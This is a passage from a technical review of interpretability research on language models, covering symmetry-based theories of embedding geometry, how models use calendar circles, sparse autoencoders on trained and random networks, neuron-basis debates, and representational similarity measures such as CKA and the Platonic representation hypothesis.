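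Shifting every month forward by one leaves the co-occurrence statistics roughly unchanged. Mathematicians call such a change a symmetry, and a set of symmetries that can be combined and undone is a group. Storan and colleagues extended the theory from shifts on a calendar or map to many other groups. Each group has its own counterparts to sine and cosine waves, which should make up the embeddings.

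The first new case is the 24 major and minor chords in 371 chorales by Bach. Moving every chord up by the same interval hardly changes which chords occur near which, and neither does inversion, a mirror image that swaps major and minor. A description with these symmetries needs 19 numbers instead of 300 and still explains 82% of the variation in the co-occurrence matrix. None of 2,000 random relabellings of the chords came near that figure. The theory then predicts two interleaved rings, one of major chords and one of minor chords, in the order of the circle of fifths. The predicted positions matched the embeddings with a cosine similarity of 0.98, and the activations of ChordBERT, a small transformer that processes chord sequences, with a similarity of 0.91.

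The second case is the night sky. Berdnikov and Liokumovich found that language models place 188 stars and constellations on a sphere. Storan and colleagues' theory predicts that the sphere is the first and strongest set of components, and that finer patterns called spherical harmonics should follow in a fixed order. They found this order in five of the seven models.

Four stargazing guides, totalling 131,000 words, showed a weaker version of the sphere (0.55, against 0.22 for shuffled positions). A general sample of Wikipedia 130 times as long showed no detectable relation to the sky, because such names mostly refer to other things there. The team chose the four guides from 24 astronomy books because their word counts correlated with positions in the sky, so the result shows that some texts contain the pattern but leaves open whether language models learned it from texts like these. Storan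 and colleagues also acknowledge that many families of words have no such symmetry, and that their theorems cover word embeddings, so only experiments can show whether they also apply to a language model's activations.

### Hierarchy and context

Karkada and colleagues did not explain hierarchical concepts, which nest inside broader ones, as owls do within birds and birds within animals. Nava and Wyart (2026) explain part of this structure in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*. They measured the distance between words by counting steps in WordNet, a database that arranges nouns in a tree from general to specific, and found that co-occurrence falls as this distance grows. If co-occurrence depended only on distance, the main components would split the tree from the top down. For organisms, the first component has the same sign for every word,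 the second separates plants from animals, and the next two separate birds from fish and flowers from trees.

The same splits appear in word embeddings and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the vectors the model uses to turn its last activation into a score for each token. Nava and Wyart conclude that a hierarchical arrangement is not necessarily evidence of a special mechanism for handling hierarchies. But unembeddings, like word embeddings, are the same in every sentence, so a theory of word pairs is more likely to work for them than for representations that change with context.

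A word's activations depend on the sentence around it, which a table of word pairs cannot capture. In Gemma 2 2B, the activation for the bare word "May" lies away from the circle in every layer. When "May" follows the words "The month of the year is", its activation moves closer to the circle from layer to layer as the model incorporates the context.

In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) found that fixed word vectors predict the coordinates of places with an R² (the share of variation explained) of 0.50 to 0.59, compared with 0.88 to 0.91 for Gurnee and Tegmark's probes on Llama-2. Part of the difference arises because places that share a name also share a word vector. To separate them, Barenholtz tried fixed vectors for individual Wikipedia articles. These did as well as the activations of Pythia-2.8B on places, and as well as those of Llama-2-7B on the years in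 which historical figures died. Much of the transformers' advantage may therefore come from identifying which place a name refers to. The rest comes mostly from putting places in the right country, and none of the representations ordered places well within a country.

Context also moves the whole circle. Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026), in *Spokes, not a Ring*, recorded Llama-3.1-8B's activations at the last word of web-page excerpts ending in a day of the week. In the plane of the circle, activations for the same day were scattered by about 0.65 of the circle's radius. They then swapped in each of the other six days, keeping the earlier text the same, and subtracted the average of the seven activations. The scatter fell to 0.23. Most of it had come from the earlier text shifting all seven days in the same direction, which leaves the distances and angles between them almost unchanged.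 Comparing single activations across prompts would therefore make the structure seem much less stable than it is.

### How models use the circle

The theory explains where the circle comes from, but not whether a model uses it. Engels and colleagues gave models prompts such as "Let's do some calendar math. Four months from January is". Llama 3 8B got 143 of 144 month problems right and Mistral 7B got 125. GPT-2 also has the circle but got only 10 right, slightly fewer than the 12 expected from guessing.

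In the two models that could do the task, the team changed the activation at the name of the month. They moved its position on the circle to that of another month and set the rest of the activation to its average over all the prompts. In the early layers, this shifted the answer towards the new month almost as strongly as replacing the entire activation did, so the later layers can evidently identify the month from its position on the circle.

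In *Arithmetic in the Wild*, Feucht, Haklay and colleagues (2026) found that Llama-3.1-8B adds months as ordinary numbers rather than by moving round the circle. Asked for the month six months after August, it treats August as 8, adds 6 to get 14, and then converts 14 to February. Copying the relevant part of the activation from this question into an ordinary addition problem made the model tend to answer 14, or sometimes 114. When this was done for all the month questions, the model gave the expected sum in more than 60% of cases and never gave a month. Copying in the other direction, from 6 + 8 into a question about months, made it tend to answer February.

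The addition takes place in layer 18, where the same 28 neurons handle months, weekdays, hours and plain numbers. The answer appears on a calendar circle only several layers later. Most of the model's errors come when the answer passes December, but even then it has often computed the right sum. For questions it got wrong, such as which month comes twenty months after October, the correct sum (here 30) could still be recovered 63% of the time. The addition itself also uses circles, but they repeat every 2, 5 or 10 steps, which suits decimal numbers rather than a twelve-month year.

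The model may not use the positions between the points on a circle either. Engels and colleagues noticed that "very early on Monday" moves Monday's activation slightly towards Sunday, and suggested that the circle might represent time continuously. Gupta and colleagues found the same shift in Llama-3.1-8B, but it was at most about 6 degrees, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases such as "very rainy" moved the activation about as far. They then pushed a day's activation halfway towards the next day's in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around". This changed the predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. An equally large push along a separate direction, running from early to late, changed it by one to two hours.

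## Sparse autoencoders on trained and untrained networks

The circle-of-months and plausibility studies looked at categories that people had already defined, the calendar months and four kinds of event. Such studies can't find a concept that nobody thought to look for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second, much simpler network that learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's activations without being given any concepts. Researchers work out afterwards what each direction represents. The directions might reflect what the model has learned, or mostly the text it processed and the SAE itself. To find out, researchers have trained SAEs on untrained networks, and have trained the same SAE repeatedly from different random seeds.

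### More concepts than dimensions

An activation with a few thousand numbers can hold only a few thousand directions at right angles to one another, but a language model has to handle far more concepts than that. Superposition is the hypothesis that models fit in the extra concepts by letting their directions overlap slightly. The overlap causes errors, because activating one concept also produces a small score for others. These errors stay manageable if concepts are sparse, meaning that only a few are active at any moment (most text, for example, has nothing to do with huskies).

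Liu, Liu and Gore found overlap of this kind in real models, according to The Decoder's *MIT study explains why scaling language models works so reliably*. They examined the output layers of OPT, GPT-2, Qwen2.5 and Pythia models with up to 70 billion parameters. Each token had its own vector, and the overlap between vectors was inversely proportional to the model's width, as a simple geometric theory predicts. The result covers only token vectors, so it does not show how models store more abstract concepts.

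A toy example shows how an SAE deals with overlap. Suppose that activations had only two numbers, and that the dictionary had three items, each of length one:

| Item | Direction |
|---|---|
| snow | (1, 0) |
| dog | (0, 1) |
| husky | (0.8, 0.6) |

The activation (4, 3) equals 4 × snow + 3 × dog, and also 5 × husky. With more items than dimensions, there are always many exact answers, so a sparsity rule is needed to choose among them.

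The SAE has two parts. Its encoder gives each item a score, and its decoder multiplies each item by its score and adds up the results:

$$z = \text{TopK}(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here *h* is the activation, *z* is the list of scores and $\hat{h}$ is the reconstruction. The columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are the dictionary items, and each item with its score is a latent. TopK enforces sparsity by keeping the *k* highest scores and setting the rest to zero. If the encoder projects the activation (4, 3) onto each item, snow scores 4, dog 3 and husky 5. With *k* = 1, TopK keeps only the husky score, and the decoder returns 5 × (0.8, 0.6) = (4, 3), a perfect reconstruction.

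Training adjusts both parts to make the squared difference between *h* and $\hat{h}$ as small as possible over millions of activations. Another common design replaces TopK with ReLU, which only sets negative scores to zero, and adds a penalty to the loss:

$$\text{loss} = \lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i |z_i|$$

With λ = 0.1, the penalty is 0.1 × (4 + 3) = 0.7 for snow and dog together and 0.5 for the husky, so both rules favour the husky. But a poodle in the snow might produce the same activation, and the SAE would still represent it as a husky. Sparsity is an assumption about how the model combines its concepts, and the loss does not test whether that assumption is correct.

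### Labels written by another model

An SAE can have more than a hundred thousand latents, too many for people to label by hand, so researchers use a language model instead. The model receives passages in which a latent activated most strongly and writes a short explanation, such as "adverbs of frequency". In a test known as fuzzing, a model is then given this explanation along with passages in which certain tokens are highlighted. The highlighted tokens activated the latent in only some of the passages, and the model has to identify which ones.

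The usual score is the probability that a correctly highlighted passage gets a higher rating than an incorrectly highlighted one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect label gives 1. A high score shows that the label predicts when the latent is active, but it doesn't show that the model learned the concept or uses it.

### Readable latents from random networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran this procedure on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on altered versions of them:

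| Version | What differs from the trained model |
|---|---|
| Re-randomised, including embeddings | Random numbers replace every weight, with the same mean and variance as in each trained weight matrix |
| Re-randomised, excluding embeddings | The same, except that the trained vectors for converting tokens to activations and back stay in place |
| Step 0 | The weights are the ones the model had before any training |
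| Noise control | The weights are the trained ones, but each occurrence of a token gets a new random vector as input |

They trained separate SAEs on the residual stream at several layers of each version, using 100 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 64 times as many latents as the activation has dimensions, with *k* = 32. They then used Llama 3.1 70B to label 100 latents from each SAE and to run the fuzzing test.

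In the largest model, the trained network's scores overlapped with those of the random networks, and only the noise control scored close to chance. The random networks were also closer to the trained model than to the noise control on common measures of reconstruction, such as the share of variance explained. The scores separated trained from random networks somewhat better in small models such as Pythia-70M, and Bricken and others had earlier found a clear difference in a one-layer transformer.

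Another standard measure is how much a model's predictions worsen when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces the original activation. This measure doesn't help compare trained and untrained networks, because a random network predicts badly with or without the replacement.

Heap and colleagues got a clearer difference by checking how many distinct tokens each latent responds to. Let $p_t$ be the share of a latent's total activation that falls on token *t*, counted over its strongest examples. The entropy of the latent is

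$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log_2 p_t$$

A latent that is active only on "dog" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that is equally active on eight different tokens has 3 bits. In the trained models, entropy rose from the early layers to the late ones. In the random networks it was generally lower and did not rise, so their latents mostly detected one word or a few. Entropy alone doesn't measure abstraction, because it was also high throughout the noise control, where latents have no connection to particular tokens or to anything else. High entropy may indicate abstraction only when the latent also has an accurate label.

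Single-word latents explain much of why a random network can look readable. The network gives "dog" the same starting vector every time, and its layers scramble that vector in the same way every time, apart from whatever attention mixes in from the surrounding text. Activations at "dog" therefore stay close together, so an SAE can devote a latent to them, and the label "the word dog" is correct. The noise control removes this consistency, which fits with the failure of its labels, although it also leaves the trained weights with no usable input. Heap and colleagues suggest that either text is already sparse and random layers preserve its structure, or random layers amplify or even create sparse structure. Their toy models show that both ideas are plausible but don't settle which is right.

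SAEs may distinguish trained networks from random ones less clearly for language than for other kinds of data. Karvonen and others found that SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained chess models than from random ones. Heap and colleagues point out that a knight fork, unlike an unusual word, is not necessarily rare in the data, so sparsity in the input need not correspond to useful concepts.

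Some latents in trained models clearly come from learned computation, as Heap and colleagues accept. Their result concerns averages over many latents, and it means that a high average score is weak evidence of conceptual structure. If a fine-tuned model had a latent labelled "honesty", a better test would be whether the latent activates on passages in which someone admits an awkward truth and the word "honesty" never appears.

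### One model, several dictionaries

Two SAEs trained on the same activations list their latents in different orders, so latent 500 in one has no particular connection with latent 500 in the other. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, paired them up with the Hungarian algorithm, which finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest average similarity. Suppose that latents A1 and A2 have these cosine similarities with B1 and B2:

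| | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| A2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |

B1 is the nearest match for both A1 and A2. Pairing B1 with A1 leaves A2 with B2, for an average of 0.5. Pairing B1 with A2 raises the average to 0.8, so the algorithm chooses that pairing.

Paulo and Belrose ran the matching algorithm once on the encoder's vectors and once on the decoder's. They counted a latent as shared if both runs gave it the same partner, with a similarity of at least 0.7 each time. Two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each, trained on one MLP in Pythia-160M, shared 42% of them. SAEs with 131,000 latents trained on Llama 3 8B shared 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained more SAEs on Pythia-160M, for a total of nine. About 35% of the latents in a typical SAE had no partner in any of the other eight.

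The SAEs were trained on the same model and the same text in the same order, and differed only in their random starting weights. These numbers therefore measure the stability of the SAEs and are not evidence that the model is unstable. The loss has many good solutions, and different starting weights lead to different ones. In the toy example, one SAE might have an item for huskies while another represents them by combining its items for snow and dog.

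Agreement also rose with longer training and fell with larger dictionaries and larger values of *k*. SAEs with the penalty term agreed more than TopK SAEs. Earlier studies that trained smaller SAEs with the penalty term on GPT-2 had found that more than 90% of latents were shared.

Many of the unshared latents were readable. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its label predicted its activity well. Its assigned partner in the other SAE responded to fragments inside longer words, often in languages other than English. Shared latents had better labels on average, but a single SAE will still miss some readable latents. Paulo and Belrose conclude that an SAE is a useful way to divide up activation space, but that researchers should not treat it as a complete list of the features a model uses.

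Differences between seeds can be mistaken for effects of fine-tuning. If a researcher trains one SAE on a base model and another on its chat model, and 60% of the latents have no match, different seeds could explain the entire mismatch. Training two SAEs with different seeds on the base model would show how much mismatch to expect by chance. A crosscoder, a single SAE trained on both models at once, avoids the matching step.

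Agreement between SAEs can also mislead if they were trained from the same random seed. Google DeepMind trained every SAE in its public Gemma Scope collection from one seed, and Paulo and Belrose think this probably helped another team match latents between neighbouring layers.

### What the later layers need

A latent could have an accurate label and appear under every seed without affecting what the model does. In *When Do Concepts Become Functionally Sufficient During Language-Model Training?*, Bernas, Chevalier and colleagues (2026) tested which parts of an activation are enough to preserve a model's predictions. They studied seven models, including three from the Pythia family and OLMo-1B, at eight checkpoints (copies of a model saved during training).

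They didn't use SAEs. Four older mathematical methods, one of them a close relative of principal component analysis, split the activations into components, and each component got a dial running from 0 (removed) to 1 (kept). An algorithm set the dials to preserve some chosen target, with a penalty on their total. The team then put the reduced activation back into the model and ran the remaining layers on new sentences. These are the typical results:

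| Dials set to preserve | Total of the dials, as a share of the maximum | Change in predictions | Loss of accuracy | Error in the activation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The activation itself | 73.0% | 0.009 | 0.37 points | 0.215 |
| What a simple readout can decode | 83.4% | 0.014 | 0.47 points | 0.270 |
| The model's own predictions | 6.6% | 0.020 | 0.80 points | 0.959 |

The change in predictions is given as a fraction of the model's original prediction loss, so 0.020 means 2% of that loss. Replacing every activation with the average activation would give an error of 1. The reduced activations in the bottom row are almost that inaccurate, yet the predictions hardly change.

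Bernas and colleagues explain this with an approximation for small changes:

$$\text{change in predictions} \approx \tfrac{1}{2} \times \text{sensitivity} \times \text{squared error}$$

Sensitivity is how strongly the later layers respond to changes in the directions where the errors occur. A large error does little harm in directions that the later layers don't use. But the SAE's reconstruction loss weights all directions equally, so training can devote many latents to variation that the rest of the network hardly uses.

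The 6.6% figure depends on the strength of the penalty, which the team kept at one value throughout. The result shows only that these components are sufficient to preserve the predictions. A different set might do so equally well, and the components may not match any concept a person would recognise.

In a separate test, the team trained a conversion between earlier checkpoints and the finished model, then used components from the earlier checkpoints to rebuild the finished model's activations. This kept 28.6% of the dial total and lowered accuracy by 2.68 points. The activation error was 1.006, slightly worse than using the average. The early components could therefore largely support the final model's predictions without reproducing its activations, although the trained conversion may partly explain this result. The patterns over training and across layers also varied between models, so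 there was no common point at which concepts became useful.

### Neurons or latents

Some researchers now argue that no second network is needed, because the model's own neurons are suitable units. A neuron in an MLP computes one number from the residual stream, multiplies a fixed vector by it and adds the result back to the stream. The 28 neurons that add months and plain numbers in Llama-3.1-8B are examples. Researchers had mostly given up on neurons because many seemed polysemantic, responding to unrelated things. The standard example was a neuron in an image model that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. One proposed explanation was superposition, in which a network with too few neurons has to use the same ones to represent unrelated concepts.

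In October 2026, Cammarata argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, that this explanation was wrong. Cammarata, who helped describe the original cat-and-car neuron, now thinks it detects a V shape. Other neurons seem to start with one meaning and extend it during training. One first detected "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". From a preliminary audit of Qwen3-32B, Cammarata estimates that about 90% of neuron poles (the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity) have one main function, about 7% have two related functions, and 2–4% remain unexplained.

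Those percentages depend heavily on what counts as one meaning. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, quoted in IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'*, objects that the definition is too loose and that several of the examples still look polysemantic. He calls the work "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* reports that Cammarata could interpret 1.7% of GPT-2 XL's neurons in 2023, and that in a new random sample of 500 he puts the share with one main meaning at about 70%. The model is the same, so the increase must come from better tools and different criteria. *NeuronScope* (2026) instead split each neuron's behaviour into several meanings in three open models, and the resulting explanations matched the neuron's activity better than single-pass explanations did.

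*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), Goodfire's technical follow-up, reports more exact tests on Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token to only a few of its many MLPs. Removing the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in those MLPs raised the model's prediction loss by 2.9%. Given a written description of a neuron, a judge model could tell passages that activate the neuron from random text with 95% accuracy. Random text is an easy comparison, since any correct hint about the topic would help. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

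The pseudonymous author inneratom-ai (2026) repeated the removal test on 23 open models in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, allowing the same 2.9% rise in loss each time. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but more neurons in total. In the Gemma 3 family, the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 in the smallest model to about 286,000 in the largest. Explaining a single prediction could therefore involve hundreds of thousands of neurons, even if each one is easy to describe.

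SAEs face a similar difficulty, and they may have no advantage in sparsity. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse as SAE latents, and they use neurons to trace how a model arrives at its output.

*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026, written in Anthropic's fellowship programme) examines both what activates a neuron and what the neuron adds to the residual stream. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct adds "John" in two seemingly unrelated contexts, text about the password-cracking program John the Ripper and text about who wrote the Gospel of John. An automatic description of when the neuron activates doesn't mention John. Neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. A neuron could still add different concepts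 on different occasions, so this result doesn't rule out every kind of polysemanticity.

Part of the disagreement disappears once we distinguish neurons from the residual stream. GPT-2 XL has 307,200 neurons, which all add their vectors to activations of 1,600 numbers, so those vectors must overlap even if each neuron has a clear role. The overlapping token vectors that Liu, Liu and Gore measured are also compatible with clear neurons. Learned dictionaries still have a use. Attention modules also write to the residual stream, and they have no neurons of this kind, so a list of active neurons can't fully describe an activation such as a month's position on the circle. An SAE trained on the residual stream can at least be used to attempt a full description. Nanda's other concern is that a researcher who understands part of what each unit does may still miss what the units do in combination,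 and this applies to both neurons and SAE features.

Practical results are mixed. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap found that steering models with neurons worked about as well as steering them with trained methods, but neurons were usually worse at detecting harmful text than classifiers trained on labelled examples. Lindsey (2026) explains in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's interpretability team has moved away from trying to decompose whole models into understandable parts and now prioritises research with nearer-term uses in safety.

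Neurons have a clear advantage for studying fine-tuning because a fine-tuned model starts from its base model's weights. Researchers can compare each neuron directly with the same neuron in the base model, without matching neurons first. Shone and Dunlap did this with models that had been deliberately given hidden behaviours, and concluded that fine-tuning reuses functions the neurons already had from pretraining. This direct comparison doesn't work for models pretrained separately, because there is no reason to expect neuron 2,760 in one to correspond to neuron 2,760 in another.

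## Comparing models with one another and with people

Researchers compare a language model with a second system by giving both the same items and checking whether items that are close together in one are also close together in the other. The second system can be a separately trained language model, a vision model or a group of people.

### Three scores for one pair of models

Suppose that two models each had activations of a single number, and that four words came out like this:

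| | dog | wolf | car | bus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | −4 | −3 | 2 | 5 |
| Model B | 3 | 5 | −6 | −2 |

The numbers don't match, but both models put the animals on one side of zero and the vehicles on the other. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), a method from neuroscience, measures this kind of agreement by comparing distances. The first step is to build a table of distances for each model and rank them from shortest to longest:

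| Pair | Distance in A | Rank in A | Distance in B | Rank in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dog–wolf | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| car–bus | 3 | 2 | 4 | 2 |
| wolf–car | 5 | 3 | 11 | 6 |
| dog–car | 6 | 4 | 9 | 5 |
| wolf–bus | 8 | 5 | 7 | 4 |
| dog–bus | 9 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

The second step is to correlate the two lists of ranks. The differences in rank are 0, 0, 3, 1, 1 and 3, and their squares sum to 20. For six pairs, the rank correlation is 1 − (6 × 20)/(6 × 35) = 0.43, on a scale from −1 to 1. The method can compare models of different widths, because a model with 2,000 numbers per activation and one with 8,000 both produce a table with one distance per pair of items.

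Centred kernel alignment (CKA) works with products instead of ranks. Let *X* be a table with one row per item and one column per number in the activation, after subtracting each column's average, and let *Y* be the same for the other model. Then

$$\text{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\lVert X^\top Y\rVert_F^2}{\lVert X^\top X\rVert_F\,\lVert Y^\top Y\rVert_F}$$

where $\lVert\cdot\rVert_F$ means squaring every entry, adding the squares and taking the root. In the example, each table has one column and already averages zero. $X^\top Y$ is (−4 × 3) + (−3 × 5) + (2 × −6) + (5 × −2) = −49, while $X^\top X$ is 54 and $Y^\top Y$ is 74. CKA is therefore 49²/(54 × 74) = 0.60, where 1 would be a perfect match. Squaring removes the minus sign, so it doesn't matter that model B puts the animals on the opposite side. With wider activations, CKA ignores rotations in the same way.

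Nearest-neighbour overlap ignores most of the distances. For each item *i*, it takes the *k* closest items in each model, $N_A(i)$ and $N_B(i)$, and averages the share that the two lists have in common:

$$\text{overlap} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_A(i)\cap N_B(i)|}{k}$$

With *k* = 1, dog and wolf are each other's nearest neighbours in both models, and so are car and bus. The overlap is 1, a perfect score. The same two models score 0.43, 0.60 or 1, depending on whether the comparison uses the order of all the distances, the overall layout or the closest neighbours.

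### The Platonic representation hypothesis

In 2024, Huh, Cheung, Wang and Isola proposed that neural networks converge on a shared statistical model of reality as they become more capable, even if they have different architectures and learn from different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, after Plato's view that a single reality lies behind appearances. For their main evidence, they gave pictures to vision models and the matching captions to language models, then compared which items each model represented as similar. Language models that were better at predicting text had patterns of similarity closer to those of the vision models.

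If the Platonic Representation Hypothesis is right, some conceptual structure isn't specific to any one model or even to text. But the evidence depends on comparing scores between small and large models. In *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) found two reasons why these scores can rise with model size even when the models' representations aren't converging.

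The first is width, the number of values in each activation. If the width is much larger than the number of items being compared, random activations lie almost at right angles to one another, and every item is about equally far from every other. Two unrelated models can then produce very similar tables, because both tables are nearly uniform. In simulations with unrelated random numbers, CKA rose towards 0.8 as the width grew. Nearest-neighbour overlap is much less affected. For unrelated models, it averages *k*/(*n* − 1) at any width, where *k* is the number of neighbours and *n* is the number of items. With 10 neighbours and 1,024 items, that is about 0.01.

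Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Nobody knows in advance which layers of two models correspond, so researchers usually compare every pair and report the highest score. A 24-layer model and a 32-layer model have 768 layer pairs, any of which could score high by chance. Large models tend to be both wider and deeper than small ones, so the effects of width and depth add up.

### What remains after shuffling

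Gröger and colleagues correct for both effects by measuring how high a score gets when the items no longer correspond:

1. Compute the score with each picture matched to its own caption.
2. Shuffle the captions so that pictures and captions no longer match, leaving the activations themselves unchanged, and compute the score again.
3. Repeat this a few hundred times to build up a null distribution.
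4. Sort all the scores, including the original one, and take the value 95% of the way up as the threshold *t*.
5. Rescale the original score *s* so that the threshold becomes zero:

$$s_{\text{cal}} = \max\left(\frac{s-t}{1-t},\,0\right)$$

A raw score of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, and a perfect score stays at 1. To correct for depth as well, the team applied each shuffle to every layer at once, searched all the pairs of layers again and recorded the best score. The threshold then accounts for how much the search raises the best score by chance.

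Shuffling also shows that the perfect overlap in the toy example means little. Of the 24 ways to match model A's four words with model B's, 8 give a perfect overlap because they match each close pair in A with a close pair in B. Unrelated models of this kind would therefore get a perfect score a third of the time.

Gröger and colleagues then repeated the comparison of pictures and captions with 1,024 pairs from Wikipedia, 12 language models and 17 vision models, 204 combinations in all. For each score, they measured how strongly it correlated with the language model's ability:

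| Score | Correlation with ability, raw | Correlation with ability, calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| CKA | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| CKA with a built-in correction for width | 0.65 | −0.01 |
| Overlap of 10 nearest neighbours | 0.85 | 0.84 |
| Overlap of 100 nearest neighbours | 0.79 | 0.79 |

The overall layout is still more similar than chance, and all 204 combinations passed the shuffling test on both CKA and nearest-neighbour overlap. The increase in CKA with ability mostly disappears, although the standard version still shows a correlation of 0.45. The increase in shared neighbours barely changes. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose a weaker version, the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, in which capable models converge on which items are neighbours. Most combinations showed no agreement above chance on a version of CKA that is sensitive only to very short distances, so the models don't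 seem to agree on how close those neighbours are.

The language models come from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families, which date from 2023 or earlier. The trend may not continue in the same way among much more capable models.

### Who is related, and how closely

Unlike CKA, nearest-neighbour overlap covers only nearby items, and it measures which items are related but not how far apart they are. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, September 2026) separates these two differences with a score that covers the whole arrangement but ignores exact distances. The score compares minimum spanning trees, each of which links all the items using the smallest total length of links. In the toy example, model A's tree links dog–wolf, car–bus and wolf–car, while model B's links dog–wolf, car–bus and dog–bus. They share two of three links, so the score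 is 0.67.

This score also rose with model size on the same 204 combinations after the same calibration. Its rank correlation with nearest-neighbour overlap was 0.968. You et al. conclude that models converge on relations across the whole arrangement as well as within small neighbourhoods.

They then made both scores stricter by counting a shared link in full only if its length also matched. After putting the distances in each model on a common scale, they gave each link the weight

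$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{|\log d_A - \log d_B|}{\tau}\right)$$

where $d_A$ and $d_B$ are the link's lengths in the two models, and a smaller τ is stricter. At τ = 0.1, nearest-neighbour overlap kept 39% of its original value and the tree score kept 35%. At τ = 0.01, both kept about 6%. Some loss is inevitable, since at that setting a link whose lengths differ by just 1% gets a weight of only 0.37. The more telling result is that the increase with model size flattened out as the requirement became stricter, both for neighbours and for trees.

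The evidence that exact distances converge less is fairly strong, because it comes from two teams using different methods. The evidence for global convergence is weaker than it looks, because a score based on minimum spanning trees will tend to follow a score based on neighbours. A minimum spanning tree always includes the link from each item to its nearest neighbour, and these make up at least half of its links. You et al. acknowledge that the tree captures only one form of global structure. A harder test would leave out the nearest-neighbour links and compare only the links that join separate clusters.

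### Millions of odd ones out

Comparisons of models with people often use THINGS, a collection of 1,854 everyday objects with photographs, definitions and category labels. In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees three objects and picks the one least like the other two. *Human-like Cognitive Generalization for Large Models via Brain-in-the-loop Supervision* used human data from THINGS (2025) that include 4.7 million of these choices by 12,340 people looking at photographs.

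For *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models* (2024; published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2025), Du, Fu and colleagues collected another 4.7 million choices from AI models. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) identifies the models as ChatGPT-3.5, which works with text, and Gemini Pro Vision 1.0, which also takes images. There are about 1.06 billion ways to choose three objects from 1,854, so the collected choices cover less than half a percent of them. To fill in the rest, the team fitted a description of each object that could predict the choices.

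The fitting method, sparse positive similarity embedding, gives each object a score on each of a set of dimensions. The similarity of two objects is the sum of the products of their scores. For the objects *i*, *j* and *k*, the predicted probability that *k* is the odd one out is

$$P(k\text{ is odd}) = \frac{e^{s_{ij}}}{e^{s_{ij}}+e^{s_{ik}}+e^{s_{jk}}}$$

where $s_{ij}$ is the similarity of *i* and *j*. If dog and wolf each score 1 on a single dimension and car scores 0, the similarities are 1, 0 and 0, and the predicted probability of choosing car is 58%. An algorithm adjusts the scores to fit the choices. It doesn't allow negative scores, and a penalty pushes most scores towards zero.

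This gave 66 dimensions for each model. Many were easy to interpret, such as those for animals and fine-grained patterns, and the objects formed clusters similar to those in the human data. The dimensions also corresponded to activity in brain regions that respond especially to faces, bodies or places. Du and colleagues describe the models' representations as different from human ones but fundamentally similar. According to Xinhua (2025), the Chinese state news agency, models that take images as well as text made choices more consistent with people's.

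The study gives good evidence about how the models answer, but it derives its dimensions entirely from their choices, and a model's activations could be organised differently. For example, Llama-3.1-8B answers questions about months by adding ordinary numbers, though one might assume from its answers that it moves around its calendar circle.

Readable dimensions are also fairly weak evidence, because the fitting method favours them. If scores can't be negative, one property can't cancel out another, and the penalty favours giving each object only a few properties. Similar constraints helped sparse autoencoders find readable latents in networks with random weights. A useful control would be to generate choices from simple word vectors and fit them in the same way. If dimensions for animals and patterns appeared there too, they would be little evidence of what a language model adds.

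### Concepts without their names

Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, examined activations directly. They gave base models a description and asked for the matching word, as in a reverse dictionary. Each prompt gave example descriptions with their words, then a new description followed by an arrow. The team recorded the activation at that arrow in the second-to-last layer. "Earth's natural satellite" should therefore lead to an activation for the moon, even though the word "moon" has not appeared.

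LLaMA3-70B produced the right word for 80% of the THINGS objects after one example and 89% after 24. The examples did more than show the format. When the prompt paired a description with a random word and then asked about the same description, the model at first repeated the random word. With more correct examples for other objects, the model increasingly gave the right word instead.

The arrangement of the objects was also stable across prompts. Xu and colleagues used RSA to compare each arrangement with the one produced by 120 examples. The similarity score was 0.80 after one example and 0.97 after 24. They then compared 67 language models. Those that got more than 70% of the words right had similar arrangements, while the weaker models differed from one another and from the stronger ones. Models whose arrangements were closer to LLaMA3-70B's also did better on other language and reasoning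 tests, with a rank correlation of 0.83.

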